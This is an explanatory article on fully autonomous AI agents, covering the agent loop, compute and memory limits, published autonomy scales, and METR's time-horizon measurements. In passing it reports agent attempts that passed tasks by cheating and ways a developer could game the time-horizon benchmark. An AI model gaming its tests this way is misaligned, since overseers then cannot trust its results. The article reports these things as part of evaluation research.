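# Are fully autonomous AI agents possible, and how much computing power would they need?

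## What an AI agent is and how computing power is counted

An AI agent is a computer system in which an artificial intelligence model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, and adjusts to the results. For most agents on sale in 2026, a person sets the task, pays for the computers and checks the outcome. A fully autonomous agent would pursue a broad purpose, such as running a business or a research programme, for months or years without anyone rescuing it, correcting it or giving it resources.

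Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI agent, and the definition partly determines whether anyone can build a fully autonomous one now or, if not, what new inventions and computing power it would take and when it might arrive. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and its competitor Anthropic, whose definition is based on a model directing its own steps and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on several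 scales, one of which is level of autonomy.

A narrower definition fits the systems of 2026 better. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of programming agents, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. Within the loop, the model chooses actions, uses tools, receives the results and continues.

### The agent loop

A large language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. That is all it does, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of programming models, accordingly describes the model as something that "never acts on its own". Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions. This software is the scaffold, though many engineers say "harness". The loop runs as follows:

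1. The scaffold assembles a request from standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the task.
2. The model processes the request and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it.
3. If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the record of the job.
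4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it.

In its guide to building agents, Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a software bug. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. A test is a small program that checks whether the main program behaves as it should. On the first pass, the model produces a call to run the tests, and the scaffold returns output listing three failures. On the second, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

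An agent needs little code besides the model. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working agent named Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of code, fewer than the 33 lines of English instructions given to the model. Most of an agent's skill comes from the model. Valente first tried two freely available models, found their performance generally unsatisfactory, and got steadier results after switching to a commercial one. But *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of 13 programming agents, argues that the scaffold, the code around the model, increasingly determines how an agent behaves and what mistakes it makes. A test score therefore applies only to a particular pairing of model and scaffold, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which made the difference.

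The loop normally ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is correct. Ark completed eight of ten small programming tasks. In one of the two failures, the agent renamed a function and updated the visible test, but missed another part of the program that still used the old name. The visible tests passed, and only hidden ones exposed the error. With open-ended work, the loop may instead keep running. Anthropic warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time, and recommends a spending limit. This matters for autonomy because a purpose that lasts for years is open-ended, and the loop itself provides no way to judge whether the work is going well.

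By late 2026, agents of this kind do a good deal of ordinary work. Programmers hand them bugs to fix, features to add and old code to reorganise, and an agent may make dozens or hundreds of tool calls before a person looks at the result. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes typically running five to ten agents at once, delegating some tasks completely if the stopping conditions are clear and watching others closely. Valente had OpenAI's Codex agent write almost all of Ark, which is also an agent, and then reviewed the code by hand. An agent can also start other agents on parts of a job and receive only their final reports. Researchers now call the length of job an agent can finish alone its time horizon, and measure it in hours of skilled human work.

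### Tokens, parameters and memory

A model handles text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. The model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it processes tokens. Training is the computation that sets those parameters. The model processes enormous quantities of text and other material, and the training software repeatedly calculates how to change each parameter to improve the output. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

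During inference the parameters normally stay fixed. Changing them requires gradients, which give the direction to adjust each parameter, and usually running records called the optimiser state. Inference keeps neither, as Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) explain in *All About Transformer Inference*. They estimate that training a model with 13 billion parameters might take 40 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, 100 gigabytes for the optimiser state and about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Running the same model takes 26 gigabytes for one copy of the parameters, plus a working cache. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep the parameters fixed, because a single copy of a model serves many customers at once, and an adjustment based on one customer's job would change the answers to all the others.

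An agent that has spent a week working on a company's software therefore has the same parameters it started with. Its developer can train a new version later, but the agent does not improve on the job the way an employee does. The ordinary agent loop does not include continual learning, the term researchers use for lasting improvement from experience after training.

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at one time, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold has to send the relevant history again as text each time. If each pass through the loop adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request holds 100,000 tokens, and all hundred requests together hold about 5 million, although only 100,000 of those are new. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's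 agent avoids most of the repeated work. If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results for that part, and the computing needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the new text.

Reuse saves computation but does not enlarge the window. When the history approaches the limit, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a notes file that the scaffold adds to every request. Ark uses a cruder method, sending the four most recent steps and a short list of what the agent has already read or searched, and the agent's memory disappears when the run ends. An agent meant to work for years must keep everything it has learned on the job either in the window or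 in notes it can find again. If a summary omits an important detail, the agent loses it permanently unless the original has been kept.

### Amounts and rates of computation

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The amount of computation needed to train a model is measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, written FLOP/s, just as a car's speed is the number of kilometres it travels per hour. The two units are easy to confuse because manufacturers write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", with the final letter standing for "per second".

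Computing power for AI is usually measured against the H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists the chip's speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at 16-bit precision, which means that each number takes up 16 binary digits. That figure assumes that the numbers contain a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. *All About Rooflines* (Austin et al., 2025) points out that the peak for ordinary calculations is half as high, at about 10^15 FLOP/s.

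Chips do not reach even that peak in practice. Utilisation is the share of the peak arithmetic speed that a job really uses. Austin and colleagues put the practical ceiling for an H100 at 80 to 85% of the claimed peak, and a complete job gets less, because chips also spend time moving data and exchanging results. The time for a job follows from a simple division:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

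At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would together deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 20% utilisation, the same run would take 58 days. An estimate of computing power that leaves out utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Why memory can be the limit

A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from its memory before it can calculate with them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, which is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Agents often run into this limit because a model generates its output one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

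A model with 30 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs about 60 billion FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, called the active parameters. An H100 at peak speed could do the arithmetic for one token of the 30-billion-parameter model in 0.06 milliseconds. But at 16 bits each, the parameters fill 60 gigabytes, and fetching them from memory takes about 18 milliseconds, some 300 times as long. If the chip serves a single agent, it therefore generates at most 56 tokens per second and uses about 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed.

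Providers get around this by handling many requests together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. An H100 needs a batch of roughly 300 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. When reading a long input, the model easily reaches that number because it can process all the tokens at once. When writing, it reaches that number only if hundreds of agents or users share the chip, which Austin and colleagues consider difficult outside bulk processing.

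Sharing also helps less when histories are long. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which it rereads for every new token. Conversations can share at most part of this cache. In the 13-billion-parameter model above, the cache for a history of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such conversations take more memory than the model itself. Newer designs make the cache much smaller, but it still grows with the long histories that agents accumulate.

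Spreading a model over several chips increases the available bandwidth, but the chips must then communicate with each other. In *Inference economics of language models*, the research group Epoch AI divides the time for each step into arithmetic, memory access, network transfer and fixed delays, and finds that fixed delays in the network are a critical bottleneck when providers want fast output. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by the FLOP per token therefore gives only an upper limit on how much text its agents can write, and the true figure may be far lower.

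The same caution applies to the H100-equivalent, a common unit in estimates of the world's computing capacity, which expresses a mixed collection of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database bases the conversion on peak speed at 8-bit precision, a coarser number format now in wide use. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Converting back to FLOP/s requires specifying the precision, since an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and in November 2026 it introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview reports that capacity for running agents, measured this way, had grown nearly twice as much in a year as 8-bit computing capacity.

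## Setting a test for full autonomy

Estimating how much computing power a fully autonomous agent would need requires a way to recognise one. Researchers have published several scales that run from no autonomy to full autonomy, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank at the top of one and in the middle of another.

The differences are easier to see in the example of running a small shop for a year. Developers have already tried giving this job to agents. The agent would choose the stock, set prices, answer customers, pay suppliers and keep the accounts.

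### How the published scales differ

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role left to its user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over any part of it. A level 3 agent plans the work itself and consults the user about preferences and expert questions. A level 4 agent comes to the user only for approvals or when it is stuck, for example because it lacks a password. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

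Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0 to A.5 and grades how much a system can do alone, and in which circumstances. An A.3 system performs most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions. An A.4 system performs all of them in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system performs all of them without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's driverless cars an A.4 because the cars may request human help in unusual situations. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, an A.3 when it had tools. On their separate scale for generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, the Waymo car gets 2 out of 5 because it only drives.

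*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the levels for cars, but puts more weight on who decides when control changes hands. A robot vacuum cleaner is at L2 because it cleans a room alone but needs help with a new obstacle. An L3 surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. At L4, the system works continuously and a supervisor can override it. The example for L5 is a digital agronomist that manages planting, irrigation, pests and harvest, and revises its long-term strategy without requiring oversight.

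The step from L2 to L3 is hard because an agent must reliably recognise when a task is beyond it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, places them at L2 because they could not do this. An agent running a shop with the same weakness might file a wrong tax return without realising that it needed an accountant.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rate autonomy by how much the model controls the program, rather than by the user's role. At the bottom of their scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model can pick between two paths, choose a tool and its inputs, and decide whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Programming agents such as Codex arguably qualify already, since they routinely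 write and run code. The definition also includes the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that its developer has securely confined. But it does not require the code to work. An agent running a shop could write its own pricing software, go bankrupt within a month, and still count as fully autonomous.

| Scale | What sets the level | The shop one level below the top | The shop at the top level |
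|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The owner supplies passwords and approves large purchases | The owner can only watch or switch the agent off |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks and circumstances the system handles alone | The agent handles normal trading, and the owner takes over after a flood | The agent handles the flood too |
| Mirsky | Who decides and who can override | The agent runs the shop, and the owner can overrule it | The agent revises the shop's strategy and needs no oversight |
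| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | The agent chooses among the tools it has, and decides when to stop | The agent writes and runs new software for the shop |

Lassiter and Bent, whose September 2026 compendium sets several of these scales side by side, state that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". They may well be right, but they offer little evidence. They ran no test of their own, and the only support they cite is a 2025 article by Jovanović and Campbell in the magazine *Computer*, published before most of the agents now on sale existed. They also don't specify which scale they mean.

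*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, provides some support. It concludes that no current system fully reaches the highest of its three levels, where an agent would take a case from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up. An agent at that level could still call in a person for exceptions, so the level should be easier to reach than Mirsky's L5. This conclusion is also a judgement from the literature rather than a measurement.

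### Permission and competence

The scales also mix up what people allow an agent to do and what it can do well. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. With the same model, tools and surroundings, a developer can build an agent that asks before every action or one that never asks. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It could do sums in the background all day without supervision, so it would be highly autonomous even though it could do very little. Anyone can remove the human from an agent today, often by changing a setting in the scaffold, but whether the agent then succeeds is an open question.

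Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, use two five-level scales for this reason in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job but still needs a manager's approval. On their capability scale, advanced coding agents reach level 4. On the scale of what a company should allow, they expect most applications to stay at levels 1 to 3, where a person calls, instructs or supervises the agent. The level a company should allow depends largely on whether someone can undo a mistake. A programmer can reverse a coding agent's change to a program, but an operator may be unable to reverse a command to a chemical plant.

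In that framework, an agent's capability limits its permissions. Nothing enforces this limit outside companies that adopt it, so a shop owner could still give a bank card to an agent that can't do arithmetic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a research system's autonomy separately from its capability, its reliability and the importance of its discoveries.

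Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator repeats the tasks with approvals available, then with advice, then with closer collaboration. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate. Suppose the required rate is 90% and there are 20 shop tasks. An agent that completes 14 alone, 16 with approvals and 18 with advice is at level 3.

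This procedure takes competence into account again, because the result now depends on the help the agent needs rather than the help its developer chose to offer. But the test is only as demanding as its tasks. An agent could reach level 5 on a few hundred short office jobs and still be unable to keep a shop running for months. A 90% success rate may also be far too low if one of the failures empties the bank account.

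### Five conditions for full autonomy

None of these scales covers everything that a year in the shop would demand. The test used from here on combines parts of several of them, and the list is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. An agent is fully autonomous if it:

1. works for a year without rescue;
2. chooses its own sub-goals and next projects;
3. notices and repairs its errors and knows its limits;
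4. learns from its work;
5. pays for its own upkeep by lawful means.

The agent fails the test only if someone has to step in. The owner may still watch the shop's accounts and keep an off-switch.

The requirement for long unaided work comes from robotics, where autonomy broadly means operating without a human operator "for a protracted period of time", as Feng and colleagues note. The choice of one year gives a shop time to go through a Christmas season, a tax return and probably a supplier's failure. Businesses buy help all the time, so an accountant whom the agent finds, briefs and pays counts as a supplier, but an owner who notices that the tax return is missing and files it is rescuing the agent.

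A year is demanding because small risks accumulate. If the agent makes 20 decisions a day, it makes 7,300 in a year. Suppose that each decision carries the same independent chance, p, of a mistake that would close the shop:

chance of lasting the year = (1 − p)^7,300

If p is one in 1,000, the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of lasting the year. If p is one in 10,000, it has a 48% chance. An agent that makes potentially fatal mistakes at the higher rate but repairs 99 out of every 100 in time would have a 93% chance, so the ability to repair errors may matter more than the ability to avoid them. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but in practice the same misunderstanding can spoil hundreds of decisions. One successful year is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because about half of agents with p at one in 10,000 would pass the test. About 11% would pass three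 years in a row.

On several scales of autonomy, systems at the highest level choose their own projects. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses Zeigler's 1990 three-level scale, on which the highest level is a system that develops its own objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity requires an agent to generate its own goals and interpret vague ones. The condition here is milder. Mirsky assumes that an agent keeps a "persistent mission" while it generates and revises goals, and a person may set that mission. For example, the owner can tell the agent to run a profitable shop, but the agent has to work out for itself that the shop needs a website in March and that the website is losing money by June.

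Mirsky's L3 differs from L2 in that the agent knows its limits, but the L3 surgical robot can call a surgeon. A fully autonomous agent has no one on standby, so when it reaches its limits it must decline the job, take a safer course or hire a specialist. Lassiter and Bent list measures for both parts of the condition. One is the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early errors. Another is calibration, which compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. The evaluator groups the predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1.

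Suppose that the shop agent is 90% confident that each of 100 orders will sell within a month, and 60 do. It is 60% confident about another 100, and 60 of those sell as well. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.85. Averaging the gaps gives a respectable score but hides the agent's serious overconfidence about half of its orders, which is the kind of error that would ruin a shop.

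Adewumi and colleagues cite a distinction between automated AI, which follows its design, and autonomous AI, which learns from its environment. Lassiter and Bent treat learning and adaptation as one of five dimensions of an agent. One measure they list subtracts an agent's score without examples from its score after seeing a few. This shows whether examples help at the time, but not whether the benefit lasts. A shop agent that discovers in May that a supplier always delivers late should still order early from that supplier in November, whether it relies on notes or on continual learning.

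The last condition comes from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which describes systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources, and outlines how today's agents might become economically independent. The word "lawful" is added here to exclude an agent that funds itself with stolen card numbers. This condition also connects autonomy to the price of computing. Suppose the shop sells $20,000 of goods a month, which cost it $12,000, and spends $6,500 on rent and hired help. That leaves $1,500 to run the agent. If the agent costs $1,000 a month, the shop can cover it. If it costs $2,000, the owner has to add $500 every month, and the agent fails the test even if it runs everything else well.

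A pass-or-fail test can separate agents that pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent able to earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, instead criticizes levels for placing a chatbot and an agent that acts through other software on one continuous spectrum, even though the two differ in structure. Both points have force, and the practical answer is to publish the details, including the number of interventions, along with the verdict. An agent that needed one rescue in a year has failed, but it is far closer to full autonomy than one that needed a rescue every morning.

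### The physical version

An agent can meet all five conditions without handling physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three kinds of environment: simulated; mediated, where an agent affects the outside world through people; and physical, where it moves objects itself. The shop agent could order stock online and pay someone to fill the shelves, so its work would be largely mediated.

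A stricter version of the test would require the agent to do the physical work through machines, including unloading deliveries, cleaning the floor and repairing the machines themselves. This version is best kept separate, because an agent could be capable of managing a business even if the robot it controls drops jars, while a Waymo car drives well but can't manage a business. From here on, full autonomy means the ordinary version unless the text specifies physical work.

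### Whether anyone should build such agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they give up control. They weighed benefits and risks for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy but many foreseeable harms. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Adewumi and colleagues also want permanent human oversight, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only for a system that is contained, reliably aligned with human aims and limited in its capabilities. Feng and colleagues give the best reply, which is that human involvement can make results worse when the information is too complex for the person to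 follow. They also warn that users who approve one action after another may stop paying attention, and then their approval is no longer real oversight. Even so, they think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and they keep an off-switch for people to use. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that a human check always improves the work, but someone still needs to be able to stop the agent. A human check also needs independent evidence, which people had in 1980 but a shop owner who sees only the agent's own summary of the accounts would lack.

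## Measuring the longest task an agent can finish alone

Testing directly whether an agent can work for a year without rescue would take a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced a quicker measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

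### How the method works

The method starts with tasks that a computer can score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 of them, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files contains commands for the computer, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, which takes 8 hours, is to make a financial program run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

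People then do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and offered bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

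Next, the agent tries each task several times with no help (eight times in the original study). Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and where a task gives partial credit, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also search the records for attempts that passed by cheating, and rescore them.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)^β)

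Here t is the human time for the task, T is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when the chance of success is plotted against the logarithm of t, a scale on which each doubling of t is an equal step. The software finds the T and β that make the observed results most probable. If T = 1 hour and β = 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 80% on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, was very close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

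The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data with a more flexible curve and found that, for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

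### What the hours mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run for 27 hours, and an agent can run for a week without finishing anything. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent an afternoon.

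Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Running the shop from the previous section for a year involves both kinds of work. Answering 5,000 customers is a short task repeated, while recovering from a bad lease signed in February may depend on most of what has happened since.

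The people METR times are also newcomers to the work. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a small set of problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour task would take an experienced insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. METR therefore advises readers to think of the times as those of a new hire or a freelancer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the chart as widely shared as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, but METR's own explanation doesn't support that reading.

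The tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions, a definite right answer and requirements that don't change partway through. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Extending that line from the average score to 12 would cut success by about 70 points. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that the horizon for messy work would be far shorter. Success on the messier half of the tasks rose about as fast as on the tidier half, so the tidiness of the tasks casts serious doubt on the horizon's length in hours, but less on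 how fast it is growing.

### From one hour to the limit of the old tasks

In the first study, horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, since 2019. Some of the progress came from models recovering better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed attempts by cause. In 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. An agent working without human help would have to avoid both kinds of failure.

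By the end of 2025, models were passing most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the first GPT-4's by 35%, though neither model had changed.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
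| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row already shows a weakness in the method. When a model passes nearly every task, there is little data to fit the long end of the curve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported the figures for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally. Even with the larger set, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the tasks "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

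In June, METR (2026) again failed to find a model's upper limit when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

### How far to trust the timings

Few people have done the longest tasks under timed conditions. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian say that 29% of tasks in the whole set rely on an expert's estimate. Expense is one reason more tasks haven't been timed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

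According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of the task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three. These errors probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

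With so few tasks in each range, a handful can also change the result. *Impact of modelling assumptions* reports that when METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at anything else. The January revision reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

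The estimated horizon also depends on which curve is fitted to the results. METR tried about ten alternatives on Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Better results can even shorten the horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few real failures on those easy tasks had made the logistic curve slope more gently, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. In March, METR had also found a mistake in its fitting software, and correcting it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

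The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference in speed between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised them by 28 to 47%. Correcting for overestimated tasks lowers them, so it is hard to say whether the published hours are too high or too low.

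The doubling time stays the same if every task length is wrong by the same factor. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, horizons of 1 hour and 8 hours become 30 minutes and 4 hours, which are still three doublings apart. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

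"Robust" here refers only to the human timings. The doubling time still depends on the period and the tasks chosen. On the January task set, METR estimated it at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the original tasks.

### The November 2026 results

METR responded to the 16-hour limit with a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to measure 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), roughly half the doubling time in the original study. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

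A rough check gives a similar result. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, and 20 months passed between the two reports, which makes one doubling every 4.2 months. The two end points were measured on different sets of tasks, so exact agreement would be surprising. At the faster rate, an error of 2.3 times in the horizon amounts to only a little over four months of progress, so the uncertainty about the hours matters less for the trend than for deciding what an agent can do today.

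Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that has no answer key. In one test the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another they rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. One of the five tests that METR (2026) used on Claude Opus 5.5 in September had already covered conceptual arguments.

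Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the evaluations that models designed a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Even so, none of them could be useful if the bar is somewhat lower than what a researcher would adopt. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

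One likely cause of the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easy when a program can check the answer and much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. An agent that chooses its own projects, as the second condition for full autonomy requires, spends much of its time on decisions that are hard to check. For example, no program could have checked in March whether opening a website was a good idea for the shop. The judgement tasks therefore reflect that condition more closely than the 27-hour figure does, although they don't produce a single number that can be charted. OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's older tasks, which are easier to check.

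### Turning a 50% horizon into reliability

A business could not use an employee who failed half of all assignments. An owner needs to know how long a task can be before an agent's risk of failure passes, say, 1%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and one or two broken ones could spoil the result. The alternative is to assume a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

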